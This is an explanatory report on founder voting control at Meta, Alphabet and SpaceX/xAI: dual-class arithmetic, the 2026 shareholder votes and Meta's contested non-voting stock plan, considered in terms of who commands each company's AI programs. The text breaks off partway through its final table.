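# Founder voting control at Meta, Alphabet and xAI, and who commands their AI programs

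## The three companies, their founders and the decisions at stake

Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX are publicly traded American companies that their founders still control. Mark Zuckerberg holds more than half of the shareholder votes at Meta. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a majority at Alphabet, and Elon Musk holds one at SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Investors call this founder control, and they have mostly argued about whether a founder whom nobody can outvote spends other people's capital well. But all three companies also build large AI models, the kind behind chatbots and software agents, which raises the question of who would decide how to use the lead if one of them pulled far ahead of every other developer.

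In an August 2026 interview, Zuckerberg said centralization worried him more than any of the specific AI risks other people talk about, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). In an essay he published the same day, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, he wrote that neither he nor anyone else should be the "sole decision-maker" on how the world gets superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly everything. A few lines later he called Meta a founder-controlled company. Whether the two remarks in the essay are consistent depends on what a controlling founder controls.

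### Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX

Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Alexandr Wang leads Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that does its most advanced AI work. On October 12, 2026, Meta launched Muse Wonder and a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full. It trained both in Prometheus, a data center that draws power on the scale of a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Fried (2026) reports in *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* that the models match or beat the latest from those two companies on Meta's own benchmarks. Zuckerberg is both chairman and chief executive. Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), the document that a listed company sends its shareholders before their yearly vote, also calls him its "largest and controlling shareholder".

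Alphabet is the parent company of Google, and its Google DeepMind unit makes the Gemini models. Page and Brin sit on the board but hold no executive office. The chief executive is Sundar Pichai, a hired manager who rose through Google, and the chairman is John Hennessy, a former president of Stanford University. Pichai rearranged the AI leadership on August 5, 2026, according to a message to staff, *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs Google DeepMind and the development of Gemini, and reports to Pichai. Demis Hassabis, who had led the unit, became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist.

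The third company, xAI, makes the Grok models and is now part of SpaceX, Musk's publicly traded rocket and satellite-internet company. Musk started xAI as a private company in 2023, and it took over the social network X, formerly Twitter, in March 2025. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and listed its own shares that June, so investors who want a stake in Grok now buy SpaceX stock, which also includes the rocket business. SpaceX reports Grok, X and its AI data centers together as one line of business. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a draft of the prospectus for that listing, shows Musk as chairman, chief executive and chief technical officer, with about 82 percent of the votes after the sale of the new shares.

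### From shareholders to staff

In a corporation of this kind, shareholders elect a board of directors, which chooses the chief executive and other senior officers and can dismiss them. The officers hire and direct everyone else. Shareholders and directors exercise control mostly by choosing people. Shareholders do not tell directors which products to make, and directors seldom tell engineers how to make them.

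The agendas of the 2026 annual meetings show how little say shareholders have over AI through their votes. Meta asked its shareholders to elect twelve directors, ratify the choice of auditor and vote on ten proposals from other shareholders. Two of the ten were directly about AI. One requested a report on how the company oversees its use of data for AI, and the other an assessment of how its chatbots affect data protection. Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) lists the election of ten directors, ratification of the auditor, more shares for the staff stock plan, an advisory vote on executive pay and some shareholder proposals. Neither board asked shareholders to vote on what the next model should be able to do or who should have it.

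A shareholder with a majority of votes exercises control by electing directors. At Meta and Alphabet every director stands for election every year, and Alphabet's shareholders can also remove a director without giving a reason. At SpaceX the holders of Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, alone elect a majority of the board. Meta states that its executive officers serve at the board's discretion. Zuckerberg and Musk each elect directors who have the authority to dismiss him, while Page and Brin elect directors who have the authority to dismiss Pichai.

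Meta's directors have a legal obligation of loyalty and care, called fiduciary duty, to the company itself rather than to its founder. Meta counts eleven of its twelve directors as independent, meaning that they have no significant tie to the company or its management. Zuckerberg still has enough votes to unseat any of them.

### Profits, votes, office and command

People often say that Zuckerberg "owns" Meta or that Musk "owns" xAI, using one word for four things that can belong to four different people.

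Anyone with a brokerage account can buy a share of Alphabet's profits through its Class C stock, which carries no vote on ordinary business. The notice for Alphabet's June 2026 meeting invited holders of Class A and Class B shares to take part, while everyone else could watch on YouTube.

Page and Brin can together decide who sits on Alphabet's board, but their votes don't authorize either of them to direct Google's engineers.

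That authority comes with an office. Pichai has it as chief executive, and Kavukcuoglu and Wang each have part of it, but none of the three has voting control of the company he works for. Their authority is delegated, and someone above them can take it back. Zuckerberg and Musk have both the office and voting control.

Operational command is the practical ability to have AI systems trained, changed, deployed, stopped or used for some purpose. People usually have it because of the office they hold, but the match is imperfect. A chief executive who orders a new model depends on researchers who may work slowly or leave for a rival. An engineer with the right credentials can halt a training run without owning any shares. A thief who copied a model's weights (the numbers, produced by training, that make up the model) would command that copy without any stock, vote or office.

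Zuckerberg defends Meta by relying on the difference between a chief executive's authority and a founder's voting control. He conceded that Meta is founder-controlled, but added that the chief executives of all the leading AI labs currently have extensive authority over releases. The comparison suits him because it makes Meta look like the other labs. It is probably right about day-to-day operations, since a chief executive gives the same orders whether or not he can outvote his shareholders. The votes matter when somebody wants to overrule or replace him, and a company can go for years without anyone trying.

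### What there is to decide

Commanding an AI program means deciding what to train, how much compute to give it, who may access the model, what to instruct it to do, when to release it and when to stop. Compute is the chips and data centers used to train and run models.

Deciding what to train partly means choosing which abilities to favor. Zuckerberg and Wang discussed this choice in an interview, *Muse Wonder* (Cheeky Pint, 2026). Zuckerberg said that Wang had focused from the beginning on making the models good with images and video as well as text, because that is what people use Meta's services for. The host, John Collison, is the brother and business partner of a Meta director, and the conversation is friendly. Here a hired executive shaped the program and the founder agreed with him. Most such decisions probably go this way, but this example doesn't show what would have happened if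 they had disagreed.

Decisions about compute involve very large sums. In the same interview, Zuckerberg recalled that at the end of 2025, when Meta was about to commit something like $100 billion or $200 billion before he had seen the models, he asked Wang whether he was sure it would work. He told the story as a joke and kept the figure loose, but it is a first-hand account of a founder betting that much on a subordinate's assurance. Companies must also decide who gets to use the compute. SpaceX has a contract to supply Anthropic, a competitor of xAI, with compute for $1.25 billion a month, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out*. Chips used by Anthropic are not training Grok, so someone at SpaceX had to choose the revenue over using that compute for Grok.

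A company can give different people different levels of access to its models. Meta offers Muse Wonder to outside developers but keeps Muse Wonder Full for subscribers to its coding product. SpaceX sells a version of Grok to government customers. Zuckerberg has proposed that leading labs give the government intermediate checkpoints, which are snapshots of a model still in training. Officials could then begin fixing weak points in critical computer systems before the public gets the finished model.

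Developers also decide what the model is told to do. They shape this through training, which instills habits and values, and through standing instructions that the model receives before a user types anything. Zuckerberg wrote that Meta's agents should share the goals of the person using them, not those of the company, within legal and safety boundaries. Someone at Meta has to set those boundaries, and the promise covers only the agents Meta offers to the public, not any it runs for itself.

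Release is the decision that outsiders see. In July 2026 Musk announced the date on which Grok 4.5 would open to the public, according to PYMNTS's *SpaceX Readies Expansion of Grok AI Model* (2026). That doesn't prove he chose the date, though few people at SpaceX could have overridden him. Some releases are also irreversible. Meta has published the weights of a model named Muse Glimmer, so anyone can download and run it, and Zuckerberg cannot recall those copies. Meta has not said whether it will also publish the weights of Muse Wonder. Its board approves the safety criteria for releasing models and reviews whether each release meets them.

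Stopping can mean halting a training run, withdrawing a product, or shutting down a system already in use. It is the decision with the most pressure against it. Zuckerberg argued in his essay that a policy delaying American releases by even a month could put the country's lead at risk. He was more cautious about AI that improves itself, writing that labs should watch such systems closely and "coordinate and adjust" at any sign of harmful behavior, but he did not say who would give the order to stop.

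### Takeoff and decisive advantage

These decisions would matter far more during a takeoff, a period in which AI capability rises very fast, largely because AI does the work of improving AI. The best-known account is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which describes a takeoff as the rise from roughly human-level machine intelligence to something far beyond it. In Bostrom's terms, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one days or less.

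A takeoff lead is the advantage in capability that one developer holds over the rest during a takeoff. Faster progress makes the same head start worth more. Suppose capability doubles every T months and one developer is L months ahead. Its models are then 2^(L/T) times as capable as the runner-up's. With a doubling time of a year, a two-month lead makes them about 12 percent more capable, which helps sell subscriptions. With a doubling time of two weeks, the same lead makes them roughly sixteen times as capable. No single number captures capability, so this only illustrates the mechanism, but it shows how a gap that looks trivial today could become enormous even if the leader stays the same number of months ahead.

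Zuckerberg described another way to reach the same outcome. He wrote that a self-improving system might find ways to get a hundred times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt, and that a lab with a small fraction of the world's compute could then outweigh everyone else combined. At a hundredfold gain, a lab with 1 percent of the world's compute would slightly outperform the other 99 percent. The premise is much less certain than the arithmetic. He offered it as a theoretical possibility, and the lab would outweigh the others only if nobody else found or copied the same improvements in time. Elsewhere in the essay he wrote that rivals in AI absorb each other's innovations within months.

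The term "decisive strategic advantage" comes from Bostrom, who defined it as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. This is a much higher bar than a takeoff lead, because a company could have the best models by a wide margin and still depend on a power grid, imported chips and a government with an army. Someone would also have to choose to use the advantage. Bostrom treated this as a separate question, asking whether a project that gained such an advantage would go on to form a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top.

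Meta's new release procedure would not necessarily cover a decision to keep a model inside the company. Zuckerberg wrote that the most dangerous scenario for control over AI is one in which leading labs train powerful models and keep them for themselves. Meta's directors oversee AI strategy in general, including the development of frontier models, as Robert Kimmitt, the lead independent director, told shareholders in April 2026. But the power Zuckerberg described giving the board applies to releases, so as he worded it, a model that Meta trained and used only internally would never come before the board for approval.

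## How ten-vote shares turn a minority stake into a majority of votes

Zuckerberg owns about 13 percent of Meta's stock but controls about 61 percent of its votes (Gioino, 2026, *Zuckerberg owns 13% of Meta but controls 61% of its votes*). The gap comes from a second class of stock. All three companies have Class A shares, which carry one vote each and can be bought by anyone, and Class B shares, which carry ten votes each and belong mostly to the founders. Investors call the Class B shares super-voting shares.

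### The arithmetic

Suppose a company has N voting shares. The founder holds a fraction s of them, all Class B, and everyone else holds Class A. The founder then has 10sN votes and the others have (1 − s)N, which makes (1 + 9s)N votes in total. The founder's portion of the votes is

v = 10s / (1 + 9s)

Setting v to one half gives 20s = 1 + 9s, so s = 1/11, or about 9.1 percent. A founder with slightly more than an eleventh of the voting shares can outvote all the other shareholders combined. If the founder's shares carry k votes each, the threshold is 1/(k + 1), so twenty-vote shares would lower it to about 4.8 percent.

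A 5 percent stake held in ten-vote shares carries 34 percent of the votes, a 13 percent stake carries 60 percent and a 20 percent stake carries 71 percent. Each extra percentage point of stock adds fewer votes as the stake grows. Near the threshold for a majority, it adds about three points of votes, so a founder there can lose control by selling a little stock.

On April 6, 2026, the record date that determined who could vote at its annual meeting, Alphabet had 835.8 million Class B shares and 5,823.7 million Class A shares, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings. Class B was therefore 12.55 percent of the voting shares, and the formula gives it 1.255 / 2.1295, or 58.9 percent, of the votes. Alphabet also has 5.5 billion non-voting Class C shares, so Class B is only 6.9 percent of all its stock.

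The formula assumes that the founder holds all the Class B shares. At Alphabet, other people also hold some of these ten-vote shares, so Page and Brin need a larger stake for a majority. Half of Alphabet's 14.18 billion votes is 7.09 billion, so the two need about 709 million Class B shares between them, or 10.6 percent of the voting shares instead of the formula's 9.1 percent. Their reported votes correspond to about 747 million Class B shares.

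### What the founders hold

The table gives the latest figures for each founder. Alphabet's come from the same analysis, and the two Class B percentages are calculated from the founders' votes, assuming they own hardly any Class A shares. Zuckerberg's 60.6 percent comes from Rijo (2026), *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions*. Musk's votes after the listing come from SpaceX's filings, and his 48.4 percent stake comes from Chowdhury (2026), *Elon Musk's SpaceX stake valued at nearly $907 billion after IPO*.

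| Company | Holder | Stock held | Share of votes | As of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Zuckerberg | about 13% of all shares | 60.6% | autumn 2026 |
| Alphabet | Page | about 46.5% of Class B | 27.4% | April 6, 2026 |
| Alphabet | Brin | about 43% of Class B | 25.3% | April 6, 2026 |
| Alphabet | Page and Brin together | about 89% of Class B | 52.7% | April 6, 2026 |
| SpaceX | Musk, before the offering | 12.3% of Class A and 93.6% of Class B | 85.1% | spring 2026 |
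| SpaceX | Musk, after the offering | 48.4% of all shares, some not yet vested | 82.3% | June 2026 (votes), August 2026 (stock) |

Meta's most recent document gives a lower figure for Zuckerberg's voting power. On October 20, 2026, he approved a new class of non-voting stock by written consent, meaning that holders of enough votes signed a document instead of voting at a shareholder meeting. Meta's *Schedule 14C Information Statement* (2026), which notified the other shareholders, puts the signers' voting power at 56.1 percent. The signers were seven holding companies, CZI Holdings and six with Chan Zuckerberg Holdings in their names, which together owned 315,826,951 Class B shares. The 56.1 percent counts only those shares. Zuckerberg controls others, but he did not need them because any signed majority was enough. The 4.5-point difference between the two figures corresponds to about 25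 million more Class B shares.

Both figures will change. Meta has launched a sale of $22.5 billion of Class A stock through forward agreements, under which it issues the shares later, and each new share slightly dilutes Zuckerberg's percentage. At a market value of around $1.5 trillion, a sale of that size would lower his percentage by less than half a point.

Neither Page nor Brin alone has a majority of Alphabet's votes. If they disagreed, the holders of the other 47.3 percent would decide between them. Zuckerberg and Musk do not need a partner's agreement.

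### SpaceX's conflicting figures

Published figures for Musk's share of the votes at SpaceX range from 79 to 85 percent. In April, The Next Web's *SpaceX's public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026) reported that he held about 79 percent of the votes with 42 percent of the equity. Semafor gave 85 percent, The Motley Fool 85.1 percent and Fortune (2026) 82.4 percent.

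The figures differ mostly because of timing. Musk held 85.1 percent of the votes before the company sold new stock. On the cover of its June 3 draft prospectus, SpaceX put his share after the sale at 82.4 percent, or 82.3 percent if the banks running it used their option to buy another 83.3 million shares. The final prospectus repeats both numbers, according to orthogonal.info's *The SpaceX 424B Prospectus Is Free on SEC EDGAR* (2026). SpaceX (2026) then announced that the banks had used the whole option, which brought the sale to 638,888,888 shares, so 82.3 percent is the right figure for when the offering closed. The Next Web's 79 percent predates the June documents, and nothing in them supports it.

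The new stock explains only part of the drop from 85.1 percent. According to *Who will benefit most from SpaceX IPO* (2026), Musk holds nearly 5.6 billion Class B shares and just under 850 million Class A shares. That gave him close to 57 billion of the roughly 67 billion votes before the sale. Adding 0.64 billion one-vote shares would lower his share of the votes by less than a percentage point. Some of the remaining drop may come from SpaceX converting its old Class C stock into Class A at the listing.

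### Votes on shares that Musk has not yet earned

Musk's Class B holding in SpaceX includes 1,302,072,285 restricted shares, which he will forfeit unless the company meets certain targets. SpaceX states that he can vote all of them in the meantime.

The board granted Musk a billion of these shares on January 13, 2026. They vest, or become his to keep, in fifteen steps as SpaceX's market value climbs from $500 billion to $7.5 trillion, but none vests until SpaceX has also established a permanent human colony on Mars with at least a million inhabitants. The remaining 302 million vest in twelve steps, from a market value of $1.065 trillion to one of $6.565 trillion, and only once SpaceX has data centers off Earth that can deliver 100 terawatts of compute a year. He must also still work for the company when the board certifies each step.

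The smaller grant replaced an award that Musk had brought with him from xAI. Under that award he would have received Class A shares as the company's valuation passed each of twelve milestones, and he had already received 25.2 million shares for the first. In March 2026 the board cancelled the entire award and gave him Class B shares instead, about as many as he would have received for reaching all twelve milestones. The Class B shares carry ten votes each instead of one, and he can vote them before he earns them, which the xAI award did not allow.

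The two grants carry 13 billion votes, roughly 19 percent of the company's total. Musk does not need them for control, because he would still have about 78 percent of the remaining votes if SpaceX cancelled every restricted share. But the voting rights that come with the payment for building a city on Mars took effect immediately, and they let him sell or give away more of his other shares without losing his majority.

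### What the majority did at the 2026 meetings

Alphabet's shareholders met online on June 5, 2026. They elected all ten directors, passed every other board proposal, and rejected all ten shareholder proposals. Page and Brin hold 52.7 percent of the votes, but their votes made up a larger share of those cast because holders of only 91.3 percent took part. On most items, shareholders cast about 12.4 billion votes. If the two founders voted all their shares, as they presumably did, they cast about 60 percent of that total.

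A pension plan at NorthStar Asset Management and Mercy Investment sponsored a proposal asking the company to move to one vote per share within seven years, which would have ended the founders' voting advantage. The proposal received 31.1 percent of the vote. Class A holders cast only about 4 billion votes, so if every Class B share voted against the proposal, it could have received at most 32.4 percent.

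Alphabet does not publish results by share class, so support among its other shareholders can only be estimated. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* assumes that every Class B share voted with the board. For a shareholder proposal, it therefore subtracts 8.36 billion votes from both the "against" column and the total. Support for one vote per share was 31.1 percent with the Class B votes included and an estimated 95.9 percent without them.

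The analysis calls this method conservative, but for shareholder proposals it is the opposite, because it gives the highest Class A support the count allows. If some Class B holders did not vote or voted for a proposal, more of the votes against it came from Class A holders. The possible error is limited because Alphabet's directors and executive officers hold 92.2 percent of Class B, leaving about 65 million shares with other holders. Even if all of those holders had voted for the one-vote-per-share proposal, Class A support would still have been about 80 percent. The executive pay estimate is less secure. Support for the pay plan falls from 80.8 percent as counted to 40.7 percent without Class B, but it would be about 57 percent if the outside Class B holders had all opposed the plan.

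Meta held its meeting on May 27, 2026, and also reports only combined vote totals. But Meta's *Form 8-K* (2026), the filing that announced the results, lists 342,307,492 Class B shares as present. Nearly all of them are probably Zuckerberg's, since his 60.6 percent of Meta's votes comes to about 341 million Class B shares. Assuming that Class B sided with the board is therefore little more than assuming that Zuckerberg agreed with the board he chairs.

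The one-vote-per-share proposal at Meta received 26.4 percent support, with 1,312.7 million votes for, 3,647.7 million against and 8.3 million abstentions. Class B shares accounted for 3,423.1 million of the votes against. Without them, 224.6 million votes against remain, and support rises to 84.9 percent. The proposal's sponsors had put outside support at 88 percent in 2025, according to PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta*, an entry in an investor network's database of shareholder resolutions.

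The table gives the same estimate for the proposals on voting rights, pay and AI. The total includes abstentions but excludes shares whose brokers had no instructions from the owner.

| Meeting | Proposal | Support as counted | Estimated support without Class B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | One vote per share | 31.1% | 95.9% |
| Alphabet | Report on oversight of data used for AI | 12.2% | 37.6% |
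| Alphabet | Report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Alphabet | AI oversight in the audit committee's charter | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Alphabet | Report on water use and AI | 1.5% | 4.6% |
| Meta | Yearly vote on executive pay | 27.1% | 87.2% |
| Meta | One vote per share | 26.4% | 84.9% |
| Meta | Voting results by share class | 20.1% | 64.6% |
| Meta | Report on oversight of data used for AI | 10.1% | 32.6% |
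| Meta | Data protection assessment of AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.2% |

Zuckerberg's votes reversed the outcome of three proposals at Meta, on the structure of the stock, how often shareholders vote on pay, and whether the company should publish vote results by share class. The last proposal would have made estimates like the ones above unnecessary. The Illinois State Treasurer (2026) wrote to fellow shareholders urging them to support it. Meta recommended voting against it, saying that its disclosures were already transparent and that the extra information would not benefit shareholders.

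The results of the director elections are more mixed. Zuckerberg won 93.6 percent of the votes and would have had about 79 percent without Class B, so most other shareholders also wanted him on the board. John Elkann, the chief executive of the investment company Exor, won 82.7 percent, but only about 44 percent of the votes outside Class B. At Alphabet, support for the chairman, John Hennessy, drops from 85 percent to an estimated 54 percent without the founders' votes. Alphabet requires directors who fail to win a majority to offer to resign, so he would have come within a few points of having to do so.

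The founders' votes did not change the outcome of any of the six AI proposals at the two companies. Even with those votes subtracted, none of the proposals comes near half, and the true figures may be lower because the method overstates support. The audit committee proposal at Alphabet, from the pension plan of the United Church of Canada, would have written responsibility for AI into the committee's charter. Of the six, it came closest to changing who oversees AI at the company, and at most about one Class A vote in nine supported it. Alphabet's board replied that it already had the technical expertise and had set up a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025. That committee met once before the end of the year.

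These votes are weak evidence that outside shareholders are content with how the founders run AI. Five of the six proposals asked for a report or an assessment, which a shareholder worried about AI may still consider useless. Shareholders also knew that the founders' votes would settle the result, which gives a large fund little reason to study the details. But the votes count against the idea that ordinary shareholders would have imposed tighter control of AI in 2026 if the founders had not been able to outvote them. Most ordinary shareholders voted with the board on AI and against it on voting rights.

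SpaceX listed its shares a week after Alphabet's meeting, so it has no comparable results for that season. Shareholders other than Musk hold 17.7 percent of the votes, which is the most they could cast against him on any question the two classes decide together.

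## Raising money for AI with shares that carry no vote

Whenever a company sells new voting stock, its founder's percentage of the votes falls. This mattered little to Zuckerberg while Meta could pay for its own growth, but AI data centers now cost so much that Meta needs outside money. In the third quarter of 2026, Meta took in $64.6 billion and spent $34.9 billion on capital investment. Its free cash flow, the cash left over after operating costs and that investment, was negative $2.1 billion, down from $10.6 billion a year earlier. *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the company decided in late 2025 that it had to raise capital.

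Before that, Meta had been shrinking its share count for years by buying back Class A stock. Each purchase removed votes that other people held, which helped lift Zuckerberg's share of the votes from 53.7 percent in 2013 to 60.6 percent. Meta spent $26.3 billion on buybacks in 2025 but has bought nothing for four quarters. In the first nine months of 2026, it paid its staff $21 billion in stock that carries votes.

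### The dilution limit

Suppose a founder has F votes out of a total of V, and the company sells n new one-vote shares to other people. The founder's portion becomes F / (V + n), which reaches one half when

n = 2F − V

In Meta's figures from October 2026, the 315.8 million Class B shares behind the written consent carry 3.158 billion votes, or 56.1 percent of the total, so V is about 5.63 billion. Zuckerberg holds 60.6 percent of the votes in all, so F is about 3.41 billion. The limit is therefore 6.82 − 5.63, or about 1.2 billion new shares. The share counts in Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026) give a similar total of 5.62 billion votes for April 24. Meta had 2.54 billion shares outstanding then, so it could have enlarged its stock by nearly half before Zuckerberg lost his majority.

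Gerut reports from a company filing that Meta could have raised about $700 billion in equity before that happened. This is almost certainly the same limit in dollars, since 1.19 billion shares are worth $693 billion at $580.60 each, the price from which Zuckerberg's agreement with Meta measures later gains. The dollar figure is less reliable than the share count because it falls with the stock price. A company in trouble may need to sell the most stock when its price is lowest.

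The sale of Class A stock that Meta launched in October will only slightly reduce Zuckerberg's voting power. Meta enlarged the sale to $25 billion, or 40 million shares at $625 each, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Prices $25 Billion Class A Offering at $625 Per Share* (2026). Once Meta issues those shares, which it must do by November 19, 2027, Zuckerberg's share of the votes will fall from 60.6 to about 60.2 percent. He would lose his majority only after thirty such sales.

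The limit gets much closer if the founder also has to sell stock. In 2026 California was considering Proposition 40, a one-time 5 percent tax on billionaires' wealth, and Gioino estimated that Zuckerberg could owe $12 billion. His Class B shares become one-vote shares when he sells them, and Meta estimated that selling shares to pay the tax could cut his voting power to about 53 percent (Dina, 2026, *Zuckerberg would be ‘paying to serve’ under wealth tax, Meta says*). Meta could then issue only about 290 million more one-vote shares, worth $170 billion at $580.60 each, before he lost his majority.

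The 53 percent estimate looks too low. To fall that far, Zuckerberg would have to sell roughly 80 million Class B shares, worth nearly four times the $12 billion bill. Tax on the sale would explain part of the gap, and the estimate may include shares he has pledged to charity. Still, Rijo infers from Meta's forecasts that it must raise hundreds of billions of dollars, and a founder with about 53 percent of the vote could not let it raise all of that in voting stock without losing his majority.

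### What Zuckerberg asked for

Non-voting stock solves this problem because issuing it adds nothing to V. Meta's board gave the question to a special committee, a group of independent directors who judge deals in which the controlling shareholder has a personal interest. Its members were lead independent director Robert Kimmitt, former Microsoft executive Charles Songhurst and Tony Xu, who runs the delivery company DoorDash. Xu disclosed that he was a friend of Zuckerberg's but said this would not impair his judgment.

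The talks lasted most of the summer, and Meta called them contentious. On July 8, 2026, according to Dina, Zuckerberg told Kimmitt that the tax might force him to sell shares, and pointed out that he had taken a $1 salary since 2013. On August 3 his lawyers asked for a pay package like those that other founders had recently received. He also wanted twenty new non-voting shares for every existing share, a request the committee called "excessive". Instead, it offered a dividend just large enough to cover the tax bill, which Meta would pay only if the tax passed. At one point its members discussed resigning.

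At a board dinner on September 9, Zuckerberg said he would put his Palo Alto house up for sale on September 13. He had warned the committee that employees would notice and comment. The two sides agreed on terms on September 14.

The committee got the twenty shares down to one and avoided the pay package, but it gave up the link to the tax. Libbey (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg doesn't believe in delegation. His shareholders don't get a vote* that California's voters rejected Proposition 40 in November. Zuckerberg would therefore have received nothing under the committee's own offer, but the agreement he signed does not depend on the tax. Libbey adds that the independent directors also asked for terms that would eventually have ended his special voting rights, and that he refused.

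### The Founder Alignment Agreement

Meta plans to give every shareholder one nonvoting Class C share for each Class A or Class B share they own. Like a two-for-one stock split, this would leave everyone's percentage of the profits and votes unchanged on the day it happens. But half of Zuckerberg's stake would then be nonvoting shares, which he could sell without losing votes if not for the restrictions in a contract called the Founder Alignment Agreement.

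Zuckerberg may sell 20 percent of his new Class C shares freely. Meta calls the other 80 percent "stapled". For each stapled share he sells, he must also sell a voting share or convert a Class B share into Class A within two business days after the sale settles. If he sells or converts a voting share separately, he earns a credit toward a later sale of a stapled share, and the credit never expires. If he breaks the rule, Class B shares convert automatically, though he has five trading days to correct an honest mistake.

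If later dividends leave him with more stapled shares than voting shares, the contract loosens the rule in proportion. With two stapled shares for every voting share, he would give up one voting share for every two stapled ones he sold.

The restriction also expires gradually. At the end of each quarter, Meta releases stapled shares equal to 2.5 percent of the Class C stock he received, if he worked full-time for the whole quarter as a senior executive or as executive chair. Releasing the 80 percent therefore takes 32 such quarters, or eight years. Other quarters don't count, but he forfeits nothing.

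Meta told investors that Zuckerberg generally could not turn most of his Class C stock into cash without a matching loss of votes. That limit applies at the start but loosens each quarter. The 20 percent of his Class C stock that he could sell without losing votes is a tenth of his economic stake, so selling it would take him from 13.4 percent of Meta's stock to about 12.1 percent. After eight years he could have sold all his Class C stock and still hold 60.6 percent of the votes with about 6.7 percent of Meta's stock, if nothing else had changed. The schedule rewards him for staying in office, and the contract, as Meta described it, has no term that makes his ten-vote shares expire.

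In return he promised to live in California, or wherever Meta has its headquarters, for eight years while he leads the company, barring "material unforeseen circumstances". Meta must also pay all shareholders another Class C dividend each time the share price doubles from $580.60, as long as returns have averaged at least 10 percent a year. At that rate a price doubles in a little over seven years. Ten percent is roughly the long-run average return on American stocks, though Meta's board calls these price targets extraordinary.

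### Approval without a meeting

The board approved the plan on October 19, 2026, on the committee's unanimous recommendation. The next day Zuckerberg signed the agreement, and his holding companies approved the change to Meta's charter by written consent. They also amended the staff stock plan so that Meta could pay employees in Class C shares. Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026) told the other shareholders that there would be no meeting and that they did not need to act. Meta scheduled the new charter to take effect on January 19, 2027, and the dividend to follow within five business days.

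The board argued that Meta could use the new stock to raise capital, pay employees and buy other companies without diluting existing shareholders' votes. Hoffman (2026), in *Meta's new class of nonvoting stock lets Zuckerberg fund AI*, names recruiting AI stars as one use. The board also argued that the plan spared shareholders the expense of a pay package for Zuckerberg.

The plan protects the votes of Class A holders as well as his, but the protection is worth much more to him because they cannot outvote a majority holder.

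The size of the planned fundraising also weakens the financing argument. On October 26 Meta announced that it would raise up to $95 billion. *Meta plots $95B stock offering as AI spending drains cash flow* (Almazora, 2026) describes this as set to be the largest equity raise in the company's history. According to *Meta announces $95B offering to fund AI* (Hoffman, 2026), about $60 billion would come from the new non-voting shares and the rest from Class A shares and preferred stock that later converts into common stock. If Meta had sold the whole $95 billion as Class A stock at $625, it would have issued 152 million shares, and Zuckerberg would still have had 59 percent of the votes. Even if his share had fallen to 53 percent, he would have kept a thin majority. Meta could therefore have done this round without non-voting stock, which it needed only to keep raising money on this scale for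 years, or to let Zuckerberg sell, without endangering his majority.

### The lawsuit

Two funds of Steamfitters Local 449, a trade union branch, and two individual investors sued on behalf of all Class A holders on October 27 in the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears disputes over companies incorporated in the state. In *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan*, Dina (2026) reports that they accuse Zuckerberg of breaching the duties of a controlling shareholder, and all twelve directors of approving unfair terms that would let him sell about $23.8 billion of stock at once.

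The plaintiffs argue that Zuckerberg "bullied" the committee by threatening to block any sale of new voting shares, which would have cut off one source of money for Meta's plans, and by threatening to leave California. They call the second threat empty because the tax applied to anyone who had lived in the state on January 1, 2026, so a move in September would not have spared him. That is a good reply if the only purpose of leaving was to escape this tax, but it is weaker if the directors worried about the disruption of a chief executive publicly moving away from headquarters.

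The plaintiffs also dispute the committee's independence, noting that Xu gave at least $2 million to a political committee fighting the tax. The donation shows that he opposed the tax, but many rich Californians did so without being under Zuckerberg's influence. The friendship Xu disclosed seems a more serious problem. The committee did reject the opening request and talked of resignation, which a court could read as evidence of real bargaining. But the plaintiffs can point out that the bargaining ended five days after the announcement about the house.

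Meta responds that its board approved the plan unanimously after independent directors had recommended it, and that it will "vigorously defend against these claims". It asked for a full trial before January 19. On November 4 the court refused and scheduled a hearing for early January on whether to block the plan temporarily (Law360, *Meta Share Plan Fight Gets January Injunction Hearing*, 2026). Later that month Meta agreed not to issue the shares while the litigation continues. The German news agency dpa-AFX also reported the pause (*Meta legt neue Aktienstruktur auf Eis*, 2026). By then the court had combined ten lawsuits into one case, with a trial due in April 2027 (Scott, *April Delaware Trial Will Decide Whether Meta (NASDAQ*, 2026).

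The pause directly affects Meta's AI plans, since about $60 billion of the $95 billion was to come from stock that Meta has now agreed not to issue. Meta can still sell Class A shares, but each one reduces Zuckerberg's percentage of the votes.

The same court recently blocked a stock restructuring meant to preserve the founders' control of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, but it has allowed the company to seek immediate review. Law360's *Catching Up With Delaware's Chancery Court* calls the Meta dispute similar.

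### Google in 2012 and Facebook in 2016

Both earlier attempts to issue non-voting shares also led to lawsuits. In 2012 Page and Brin proposed a class of non-voting stock at Google, as Alphabet was then called. More than 85 percent of the Class A votes cast went against the proposal, but it passed because the founders' shares carried ten votes each. Shareholders sued, and Google settled in 2013, accepting additional governance protections and agreeing to compensate holders if the new shares traded at a discount. Google issued the shares in April 2014.

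Facebook, as Meta was then called, tried to create a class of nonvoting shares in 2016. Holders of more than 70 percent of the shares unaffiliated with Zuckerberg voted against the plan, but he outvoted them. The company dropped it in September 2017, five days before a shareholder lawsuit over the plan was due to go to trial.

| Plan | Approval | Opposition among other shareholders | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
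| Google, 2012 | Shareholder vote | Over 85% of Class A votes cast | Settled in 2013, shares issued in April 2014 |
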